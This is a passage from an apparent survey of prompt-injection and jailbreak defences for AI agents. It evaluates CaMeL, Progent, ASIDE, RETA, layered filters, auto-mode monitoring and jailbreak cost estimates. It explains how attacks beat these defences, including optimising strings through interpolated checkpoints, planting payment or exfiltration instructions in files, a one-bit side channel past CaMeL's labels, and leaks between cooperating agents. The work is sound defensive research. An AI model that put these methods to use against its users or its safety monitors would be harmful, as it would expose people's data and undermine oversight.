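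Ranking the sources also gives an attacker a reason to imitate a higher-ranking one. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ in every case they tried, usually with text written in the style of a system prompt. The text needed no reserved tokens because the model responded to its style. Their search also raised the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, from 2% to 96% on AgentDojo. A ranking does not help against a false prerequisite, because it settles conflicts between instructions and the attacker has presented the injected task as compatible with the user's.

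### Optimising an attack through the training history

A standard gradient attack often fails against SecAlign, which could mean that few successful attack strings exist or that the search can't find them. Yang and colleagues designed an audit that helps to tell these apart. It uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training:

1. The auditor optimises an attack string against an early checkpoint, which has had little defensive training and is easy to attack.
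2. The auditor uses that string as the starting point for an attack on the next checkpoint, which differs only slightly.
3. The auditor repeats this until the string works on the finished model.

On SecAlign's version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the standard attack succeeded in 6% of 50 cases, and running it for as many steps as the audit barely raised that rate. Across three models, the audit reached success rates of up to 96% against SecAlign and 100% against StruQ. Working attack strings existed, but the standard search missed them, as with the image classifiers whose defences only obscured the gradients.

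Real attackers don't have the checkpoints, but they can approximate them if the developer publishes the model's weights before and after the defensive training. Writing the original weights as θ₀ and the defended weights as θ₁, Yang and colleagues made a series of intermediate models from

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁

by raising λ from 0 to 1 in small steps. The attack then succeeded in 90% of 20 cases.

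Yang and colleagues simulated an attacker who doesn't know the user's request by optimising a single string on ten prompts and testing it on 198 others, where it worked 75.3% of the time. They then tried a string developed on SecAlign's Llama-3 model against Meta's separately released Meta-SecAlign-8B, without using that model's weights, and it worked 63.9% of the time. Strings developed on Mistral and Qwen models never worked against it. The attack is therefore most practical when a model closely related to the defended one is openly available. Most of these tests also only tried to make the model print a word, which is easier than making an agent complete several actions.

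### Giving data its own embeddings

In an ordinary model, the word "forward" has the same embedding in the user's request and in a stranger's email. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed this. Their method splits the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

ASIDE marks data by rotating the embeddings of its tokens, and leaves instruction tokens unchanged. The rotation adds no parameters, so a developer can modify an existing model and then fine-tune it to use the new embeddings. The software decides whether text is data based on its source, for example by treating every email as data. An attacker can't type anything that undoes the rotation, so ASIDE prevents forgery of the mark itself.

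ASIDE raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with models that used delimiters and a written explanation, with little change in ordinary ability. The training data contained no attacks. Across six models, the average success rate on one set of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and on another from 45.6% to 28.1%. The benefit varied a great deal between models; on the second set, the rate fell from 47% to 8.1% for Qwen3-8B but only from 43.3% to 41.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. These attacks were fixed, and StruQ and SecAlign also did well against fixed attacks before anyone optimised attacks against them.

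The same experiments suggest why labelling data perfectly isn't enough. Zverev and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens using the model's internal state. It was 100% accurate from the first layer with ASIDE, and reliable after several layers on an ordinary fine-tuned model. Both models therefore represented which text was data, yet both still followed some of the injections. The label does affect behaviour, since ASIDE followed injected text almost twice as often when the team gave that text the embeddings of instructions. But the model has learned to use the label, and nothing forces it to do so every time.

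Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that models of the usual design can never guarantee separation. They start with how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's representation of it. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. For single tokens in an ordinary model they must overlap, because the same word has the same embedding in both places. For the deeper layers, though, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap, and the classifier results suggest that it can be very small there.

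Their next steps are more persuasive. Untrusted text enters the same computation that decides which tool to call, and no finite amount of training can check every way of encoding a message. However, the property they prove unattainable is that the model's decisions stay the same when the attacker rewrites the same meaning in another form. This is not quite resistance to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every command in every email, however encoded, would satisfy it. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how often attacks will succeed. It does identify designs that the argument doesn't cover, such as using separate networks for trusted and untrusted text with a restricted connection between them, or having ordinary code outside the model decide on tool use.

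### Checking each action against the user's task

Some researchers now train the agent to examine its own next action instead of the suspicious text. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, argue that an attacker cannot change what the user asked for, however often they reword the injection. They first tested existing defences on Qwen3-4B and recorded the highest success rate that any attack achieved against each one. The average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of that rise may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that were already known to be vulnerable.

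Their own method, RETA, resembles the fuller training method in *PIPETTE*. Before each tool call, the agent writes out its reasoning, which must identify anything in the latest tool result meant to redirect it and explain how the planned call follows from the user's task alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for rejecting the injected task, completing the user's task and, with less weight, for the quality of its reasoning.

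Six adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 2.9% against RETA on Qwen3-4B, compared with 12.5% against Meta SecAlign and 32.1% with no defence. The most successful attack against RETA worked in three of the 40 cases. RETA also had the lowest average rate of the tested defences on Llama-3.1-8B, at 3.8%, but that was only 1.2 percentage points below Meta SecAlign's. On Qwen3-4B, RETA completed fewer user tasks under adaptive attack than Meta SecAlign, 55.8% compared with 69.2%.

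These are good results for a trained defence, though the attacks were fairly weak. The most successful one broke the undefended Qwen3-4B in only 57.5% of cases, while Nasr and colleagues' search broke undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro every time. None of the six attacks used the model's gradients, so these tests of RETA included nothing like Yang and colleagues' audit.

In some of the remaining failures, the agent wrote that the injected task was untrusted and then carried it out anyway. The training rewarded the outcome of the whole run and did not check that each action matched the reasoning before it. In other failures, the agent rejected information that the user's task required. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill has to take the amount and account number from the bill, so it can't pay if it distrusts everything in the document.

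### "Do what this document says"

Suppose a colleague emails the user a checklist for closing the month's accounts, and the user tells the assistant, "Do what this document says." The checklist arrives as data, but the user has asked the assistant to treat it as instructions.

Zverev and colleagues' measure penalises an assistant for following a checklist that the user has asked it to carry out. A helpful assistant carries out an extra step whether the step is in the checklist or the user types it directly. The two outputs are the same, so the assistant's separation score is zero. An assistant with a perfect score would refuse to do what the user asked. ASIDE has a similar problem. If the software labels the checklist as data, the model has learned not to follow it, and if the software labels it as instructions, any line an attacker has added is labelled as an instruction too. Zverev and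 colleagues limit ASIDE to systems in which the source of a text determines its role, and leave open the case where the software must work out the role as it runs. RETA's rule, read literally, would also block the checklist, because no individual step follows from the user's request alone.

To separate instructions from data perfectly, a system would have to identify which lines of a document the user meant to authorise. If a stranger has slipped one line into a colleague's checklist, a reliable record of who wrote each line would help, and some document editors keep one. Discarding that record before the text reaches the model makes the attack easier, so if the attack succeeds, the defence is at least partly at fault.

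If a stranger wrote the whole document, a record of authorship helps only if the user would have objected to the author. The user has authorised the contents, so an assistant that follows them is not confusing data with instructions. The fault is in the request, which gave an unknown author the user's authority. This doesn't mean the user was careless, because the harmful line may be invisible, as in Måløy's attack on Copilot, and reading the document first would not have revealed it.

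A human assistant given the same order would probably reconcile the accounts, file the receipts, and then ask why step nine sends every invoice to an outside address. The assistant can question step nine without knowing who wrote it, because the user is unlikely to have intended it. A model can make the same judgement, but an attacker can try to sway it, for instance by giving a plausible reason for step nine. The developers could instead use ordinary code to block any email to an address outside the company until the user approves it, regardless of what the document says or who wrote it.

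## Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Filters and instruction separation are supposed to stop the model from following injected instructions. A developer who limits the model's actions assumes that it will sometimes follow them, and claims only that a fooled model cannot complete certain actions. For example, a rule can hold every email to an outside address until the user approves it, whether or not the model has been fooled. An engineer can check this by reading the code that enforces the rule, but nobody can work out from a model's weights how it will respond to the next email.

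Security engineers call such code a reference monitor. Narisetty and colleagues take three requirements for one from a 1972 report by J. P. Anderson: it must check every action, an attacker must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for someone to verify. Removing the inbox assistant's sending tool meets all three easily. More ambitious designs let the assistant send some emails but not others, so the code needs information about what the user asked for, where each piece of text came from, or both.

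### A planner that never reads the mail

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the assistant into two models. A planner receives the user's request and chooses the tools, but never receives untrusted text. A second model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this idea. As Willison describes it, CaMeL turns the user's command into a series of steps in a Python-like language and checks the inputs and outputs of each step.

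Suppose the user asks the inbox assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to a colleague, Dana. A system like CaMeL would work as follows:

1. The planner reads the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, has the second model summarise them, and emails the result to Dana.
2. Ordinary code runs the program. It fetches forty messages, including the stranger's, and stores them where the planner cannot see them.
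3. The second model reads the messages and writes the summary. If the stranger's line fools it, the summary may be false or may repeat the demand for the invoice, but this model cannot open or send a file.
4. The code emails the summary to Dana. It never fetches the invoice, because no step in the program does that.

An agent has what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity if it can follow only a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted content can still affect which part of the plan runs. For example, if the plan includes an instruction to text the user when a message is urgent, a stranger can trigger the text by writing an urgent message. The paper calls this branch steering. The stranger can choose among the branches the planner wrote but cannot add one.

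### Labels on the data

Some attacks work without adding a step to the planner's program. Suppose the user says, "Send the latest invoice to the accountant who asked for it this morning." The planner doesn't know the address, so its program has the second model find it in the user's email. If the stranger has posed as the accountant, the second model may return the stranger's address, and the program will send the invoice there.

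CaMeL guards against this by recording where each value came from and who may read it. Before a tool runs, code checks the records of the tool's inputs against a policy. If the invoice's record allows only the user and two named accountants to read the invoice, the code blocks the email to the stranger's address or asks the user. The second model can't remove the record, because the code attaches it to whatever the model returns.

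*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which also tracks labels as the agent works. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains the usual scheme. One label records integrity, with T for trusted data and U for untrusted. The other records confidentiality, with L for public data and H for secret. The labels have an order:

T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H

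When a program combines two values, the result takes the more restrictive label on each scale. A summary that draws on a stranger's newsletter (U, L) and the user's private notes (T, H) is therefore both untrusted and secret (U, H). One policy might block any payment whose amount is labelled U, and another might block sending anything labelled H to an outsider. FIDES also hides selected data from its planner so that a single untrusted email doesn't make all the planner's later decisions untrusted.

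### Rules for each tool

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a checkpoint between an existing agent and its tools. The agent's model still reads everything, including the stranger's email. A policy lists the permitted tools and the permitted inputs for each, such as a single named recipient for messages, and the checkpoint's code blocks any call the policy doesn't permit.

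A language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, so the first policy permits only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. The policy-writing model therefore proposes letting the agent read mail and post to Slack, and later restricts posting to the user's account. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, which may mislead the policy-writing model into proposing a rule that permits the forwarding.

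Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* permits. Before a new policy *P*′ takes effect, a logic program called an SMT solver checks whether

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

If the new policy adds no permissions, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval from a person or a standing rule. An injection therefore cannot add a permission without this approval.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy, without later updates, cut it to 2.5%. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every proposed expansion of the policy in the main test, so the approval step did not contribute to the 1.0%. The result is useful evidence of how well GPT-4o wrote rules against those attacks, but it is not a guarantee.

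### What the guarantees leave out

None of these designs ensures that the content of a permitted action is accurate. The stranger can't obtain the invoice through Dana's summary, but can still falsify the summary. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers don't aim to prevent such harms. Shi and colleagues also don't aim to prevent attacks on text output, or attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

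Secrets can also leak through side channels, where an observer learns something from the program's behaviour even though the program sends no secret value. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example that gets past CaMeL's labels. In essence, a program starts with two public variables, *tmp* and *rich*, both true. If the user's secret bank balance is above some threshold, the program sets *tmp* to false. If *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false. If *rich* is still true, it sends an email.

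The email goes out only when the balance is high, so it reveals one bit of secret information. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret condition leads the program to change it. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that would change *rich*, so *rich* keeps its public label and CaMeL permits the email. An attacker would need the planner to write such a program, but the planner doesn't read the attacker's text, so the leak is probably easier to demonstrate than to exploit. Still, it shows that a system can enforce its label rules on every line it runs and miss a flow of information.

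The labels also have to be correct. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's code treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer text.

Peters-Gill and colleagues show how a similar mistake can leak data when agents work together. They set up three CaMeL agents, one to read a database, one to send messages and one to coordinate the other two. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. An instruction planted in the database reached the coordinator as data and did not affect its plan. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent sent Julie the summary and also emailed the applicants' details to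 an outside address. Each agent had based its plan only on input it treated as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to one another separately, much as parameterised queries do.

Another weakness of Progent is that a model writes its rules. The first policy may permit more than the task needs, even without an attack. Later updates draw on untrusted text, which may deceive both the model and the person who approves the updates. For example, a request for permission to email the accountant's new address looks ordinary, even if an attacker supplied the address.

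The hardest cases are tasks whose plan depends on untrusted text, such as paying a bill. A policy must accept the bill's payment details for the agent to pay it, but this lets whoever wrote the bill choose the payee. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose planner can authorise particular uses of untrusted data before reading any of it. Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with another payment request. When the planner could not authorise such uses in advance, Randori blocked this attack but solved fewer ordinary tasks.

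Another such task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that had a branch for each tool and chose among them based on the file's contents. With CaMeL's policy checks switched off, an injection in the file succeeded in two trials. Control-flow integrity held because the agent kept to a plan fixed in advance, but under that plan the file's contents determined everything the agent did. Fixing the plan early therefore does not solve the "do what this document says" problem.

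### What the limits cost

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used 2.7 to 2.8 times as many tokens. These are modest drawbacks for protection of this kind, but later tests by other researchers found larger ones.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, using two newer models. Its success rate was 67% on one model and 71% on the other with its policy checks off, but only 37.5% on both with the checks on. Garby and colleagues are promoting a rival system, and banking may be an unusually bad case because so many of its tasks act on the contents of files. However, Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off more broadly. Of the ten defences they tested, CaMeL was the most effective overall but caused the largest loss of utility on four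 of their five models.

A developer may get most of the protection without the policy checks. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack by what the attack required. In 97, the attack needed a step that would never appear in the planner's program, so separating the planner from untrusted text was normally enough. The labels and policies matter for the remaining third, where the plan already contains the tool the attacker wants to misuse.

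Much of the lost utility comes from planning before reading. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds a reference to a second file can open that too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for it. More capable planners seem to allow for more of these cases. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running every agent under CaMeL lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

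### Progent under adaptive attack

Most published figures for action limits come from static tests. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an injection written to defeat it. The injection presented the attacker's action as harmless and already authorised, to try to get Progent's policy-writing model to add a permission for it. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both the agent and the policy writer. The table shows the share of AgentDojo cases in which the injected task succeeded, averaged over three runs.

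| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but that attack was weak and on average did worse than the standard one. An attacker who used the better of the two in each environment would have had an average success rate of about 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the reassuring wording meant for the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey. They wrote a single template by hand and did not run a search to improve it. The agent was so limited that it ignored every injection in the office environment even without a defence, which means a third of the test provides no evidence about Progent.

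Narisetty and colleagues also did not try to complete an injected task using only actions that the policy already permitted, which is the obvious way to attack an action limit. They name this as the next experiment. Although they build security products on the same principle as Progent, they describe their result as consistent with the principle, not proof of it. In this setting, the agent with Progent completed 27.1% of user tasks under the standard attack, down from 45.2% without it, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

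Ma and colleagues' automated attacker succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 5.1% for the best earlier adaptive method. Among the defences with a low attack success rate under AgentDojo's standard attack, Progent was the only one whose rate the automated attacker could not raise.

The attacker made more progress against DRIFT, which also limits the agent's actions but has a language model judge whether retrieved instructions conflict with the user's task. On an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the standard attack succeeded against DRIFT 3.9% of the time, and this attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time. This suggests that an action limit is easier to attack where it relies on a model's judgement. But Ma and colleagues' attacker did not know which defence was running. An attacker who had read Progent's rules could look for harm that the rules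 allow, and neither study tested this.

### Agents that use a command line

Progent's rules suit an agent whose tools each do one job, such as sending an email. Many coding agents have a single tool, a command line, which can read files, install software and contact any server. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts Progent and CaMeL to such an agent. Its version of Progent splits each command into parts and checks them against a list derived from the user's task. Its version of CaMeL keeps a policy based only on the user's request, but omits the interpreter and the second model.

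They tested both on five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task for each model. Neither version reduced the attack success rate by an amount they could distinguish from chance. With the Progent version, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. That version also cut the completion rate for user tasks by about two thirds or more on three of the four models for which they recorded it.

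The way Nguyen and colleagues counted successes may explain part of this. A language model read the record of each run and marked it as compromised if the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Their guidelines for human annotators follow the same standard and count failed attempts as compromises. An action limit blocks the action but leaves the agent as easy to influence as before. If the agent tries to upload a private key and the code blocks the command, the model could still count the attack as a success. They also have a measure of concrete effects, such as an altered file, but do not report it for these two defences.

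Another reason to doubt the rise for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is that its low rate in the main benchmark came from runs that stopped early at a spending limit, so the 6.5% baseline may be too low. Nguyen and colleagues restrict their conclusion to their own adaptations, and the results are weak evidence about the original systems. Still, a developer who gives an agent a command line can't assume that Progent's AgentDojo figures will apply to that agent.

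### An output check that recorded no leaks

Ordinary code can also inspect what the model is about to send. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, by the security vendor Swept AI and the University of Michigan, such a check was the defence that recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The researchers put three secrets, including a database access code, in a model's system prompt, and the attacker played the part of the user. The check blocked any response containing a piece of text from the system prompt. (Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so the figure probably applies to each of the two configurations that included the check.)

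The attacker did adapt in general, sending ten prompts each round, some that varied its best earlier attempts and some based on the model's responses. It ranked attempts by adding 0.30 for each secret that appeared exactly in the response, 0.10 for the chatbot's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the system prompt.

The check blocks the same responses that the score rewards, so with the check in place, almost every attempt was bound to score zero and the attacker had almost no guidance about what to try next. A response that gave a secret in base64, or with hyphens between the letters, would have passed the check but also scored zero. The attacker therefore had no incentive to look for such a response, and the researchers would not have counted it as a leak. They acknowledge that encoded and paraphrased leaks can evade both the check and the scoring.

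The 15,000 attacks therefore show that the code blocked exact copies of the secret, which a programmer could have predicted by reading the code. Without any defence, the same model revealed its entire system prompt within ten rounds, so it might well have encoded the secret if asked. Adding that request to an attack is a small change, and the description of the check would suggest it to an attacker, so the check is probably trivial to bypass.

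The researchers also tested all their other defences together without the output check. In 5,000 attacks, the highest score was 0.10, less than the score for a single secret. No exact secret leaked in this test either, so even by the study's own measure, the output check was not the only thing preventing leaks.

Code that permits email only to approved addresses can stop the inbox assistant's message to the stranger without reading it. If the developers relied on inspecting content instead, they would have to recognise the invoice's details in every language and encoding that the model can write.

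## Partial and layered defences

A check that blocks only exact copies of a secret is probably easy to bypass, but a company may still be safer with it than without it. A defence is robust if an adaptive attacker with a realistic budget cannot reliably beat it, but one that falls short of this is still useful if it prevents enough harm from the attacks that actually occur to be worth deploying.

Suppose 1,000 malicious emails reach the inbox assistant in a year. Of these, 990 are copies of attacks published on the internet, and ten come from someone who has studied the filter. If the filter stops 95% of the copies and none of the other ten, about 60 emails get through. The filter is useful but not robust. Those ten emails may still do most of the damage, since someone who takes the trouble to study a filter is probably after something valuable.

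### What a beatable defence can do

Besides stopping copied attacks, a defence can make an attack take more effort than it is worth. Few thieves would spend a week rewording an email to get one small invoice. This works less well for a popular product, because the attacker can develop an injection once and use it on every customer. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report published with a new model), Anthropic points out that one injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page.

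A temporary defence is also worth having if its replacement is ready before attackers break it. OpenAI runs an automated attacker against its own browser agent and gives it access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. The company then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that work.

Such repairs can help a defence catch attacks the developer has never seen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes auto mode, in which an automated check reviews a coding agent's actions so the user does not have to approve each one. Apollo Research, a safety company, gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld another. The strengthened check caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed.

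Finally, blocked attacks can warn the operator. Take the earlier example of a filter that misses 2% of attempts at random, and suppose the operator notices one in ten of the blocked emails and then shuts the attacker out. On each attempt, the attacker has a 0.02 chance of success and a 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098 chance of discovery, so the chance of succeeding before being discovered is

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.098) ≈ 17%

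The benefit disappears if nobody reads the warnings, or if the attacker can practise on another copy of the product.

### How it can leave people less safe

Willison (2022) first argued that 99% is a failing grade in security in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*. Willison (2025) rejects the common reply that no security fix is perfect, because parameterised queries, applied correctly, stop SQL injection completely. If a programmer applies them wrongly, correcting the mistake restores full protection, but retraining a filter offers no such guarantee. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison is equally dismissive of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks.

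The 2022 article allows that 95% may be enough for some applications. A malicious input does little harm if its only effect is a strange answer that nobody but the person who typed it sees.

A good test result can also lead people to trust a defence too much. In the Opus 5 system card, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. The Decoder reported this under the optimistic headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though it explained in the article that the result holds only with the extra protection running. Even for scenarios of the same kind, no successes in 129 is statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%.

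Confidence in a defence does the most harm when it leads someone to give the agent more power. In the example above, the filter cut the number of emails that got through by a factor of about 17. If the user then connects the assistant to a bank account, and each successful attack does 17 times as much damage, the total damage is about what it would have been without the filter or the bank account.

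Auto mode raises this worry because it lets an agent work for longer without supervision. Anthropic replies that the supervision was already poor. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or turned them off for shell commands. Auto mode is probably an improvement for those users, but someone who used to read every prompt carefully may lose some protection.

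Less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, Willison (2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack that got past auto mode 80% of the time. Willison later agreed that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions. In a few runs, the agent detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

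### Two filters that each miss 10%

Physical engineers cope with unreliable materials by adding redundancy. An article in *The Economist* recommends the same for software built on language models, and Willison mostly agrees with it. But redundancy protects a bridge partly because nobody is choosing a load to break both girders, whereas an attacker can look for a prompt injection that gets past every layer of defence.

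Suppose filter A misses a share *a* of attacks, and filter B misses a share *b* of the attacks that A missed. Together they miss

*a* × *b*

The miss rates of two filters tested separately don't determine how many attacks get past both. Suppose filters A and B each miss 10% of attacks when tested alone. If their misses are independent, B also misses 10% of the attacks that A misses, so the pair misses 1% of all attacks. If every attack that gets past A also gets past B, because the same rewording works on both, the pair misses 10% and the second filter adds nothing.

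Most real pairs probably fall in between. Suppose 2% of attacks use a pretext that no filter of this type can detect, and each filter independently misses about 8.2% of the rest, so that each misses about 10% of attacks overall. Two filters together then miss about 2.7% of attacks and three miss about 2.1%, but adding more filters of this type can't bring the rate below 2%.

All these figures hold only for a fixed mix of attacks. An adaptive attacker who discovers the pretext will use it every time, and every email will get through. The attacker needs only one email that fools the model and gets past every filter, however few emails each filter misses. An automated search can look for such an email by adding each filter's score to its objective, as Zhan and colleagues did with a single detector. Each extra filter may still make the search take longer.

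Extra filters can also block more legitimate mail. If two filters each flag 1% of clean emails and either can block a message, together they block 2% if they flag entirely different emails, but only 1% if they flag the same ones.

Anthropic's study of auto mode makes it possible to calculate the overlap for one real pair of checks. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Combining the published counts gives:

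| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers' misses were independent of auto mode's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused six. Using both checks would have missed 10.4% of the dangerous commands, barely better than the 11.0% that auto mode missed alone. The commands were not injections, and nobody had chosen them to get past both checks.

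### Layers with less in common

Two filters trained on similar attacks are likely to miss many of the same injections. Adding instruction separation may not help much, because an injection disguised as a routine step can get past both the filters and the separation.

A filter and a limit on the model's actions block attacks in different ways. Rewording an email may get it past the filter, but it won't add the attacker's address to a list of approved recipients. An attacker who wants the model to send them an invoice therefore has to solve a second, unrelated problem. An attack that only makes the model write a false summary can still get past both defences, since it may need no suspicious wording and no forbidden action.

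Auto mode follows a similar principle with two layers, a scan of the text that tools return and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic tested its models with and without added layers, and the effect was clearest for the older Claude Opus 4.8. The browser test used both layers, while the other two tests used only the scan.

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Successful attempts, no added layers | Successful attempts, layers on | Scenarios broken, no added layers | Scenarios broken, layers on |
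|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, with reasoning | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Coding, without reasoning | 17.44% | 4.11% | 38 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Screen control, with reasoning | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

In the coding test, the scan stopped about three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but an attacker with 200 tries still broke 26 of the 40 scenarios. In the screen-control test, it did not reduce the number of broken scenarios. The result was much better in the browser test, though the attacker there had only ten tries per scenario.

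The system card says the two layers of auto mode "fail independently", but the browser figures can't confirm this. Attacks succeeded about 1/400 as often with auto mode on as without it. That result could come from two independent layers that each missed 5% of otherwise successful attacks, or from one layer that missed 0.25% and another that did nothing. Readers could tell these cases apart only if Anthropic published results for each layer alone.

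The model itself can matter more than the layers around it. In the coding test without reasoning, 0.41% of attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with no added layer, compared with 4.11% against the older model with one. Part of that gap may come from the test, because the attacker developed its methods on earlier models and then reused them on the new one.

The same problem affects the most quoted result for auto mode. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test it, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. But even without safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The attacks had also been developed against an older model. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking tired people to approve every step, but he wants more independent confirmation and prefers to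 keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

### What a jailbreak costs

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it costs to beat the safeguards of finished commercial models. In July 2026, the team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, combined 67 known jailbreaking techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The attacks sought help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these areas.

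| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random set | Universal jailbreaks, expert set | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The estimates are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. The attacker first tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, and runs the full test of about a hundred requests only if at least four of the eight succeed. Without that first step, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 rises from $102 to $719. The dollar figures therefore depend heavily on the attacker's method, but the ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

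Timm and colleagues think the two most resistant models benefited from more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is plausible, and it suggests that layers can greatly increase the effort an attack takes. But Timm and colleagues did not switch any layers off, so they can't separate the effect of the layers from that of the models' training.

These were also jailbreaks, and resistance to them may not carry over to prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. Anthropic, a competitor, reports that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 20% chance of success against that model and a 2% chance against Claude Opus 5, on a benchmark of indirect injections built with the security company Gray Swan.

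Timm and colleagues did not test methods that revise an attack after seeing the target's response, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the omission matters most for the two models on which they found no working attack.

### A standard that can only be failed

FAR.AI uses these tests to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help in the dangerous areas.

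A secure model would pass the standard, so a model that fails is not secure. Timm and colleagues say that passing does not guarantee security, however. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to a technique that isn't on the list, or to an attacker who adapts.

Compared with human judgements on 600 responses, the automated scoring wrongly reported a jailbreak in 2.3% of the responses that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real ones. This is another reason to trust a failure more than a pass, because a failure is unlikely to be a scoring mistake, while a pass could include successful attacks that the scoring missed.

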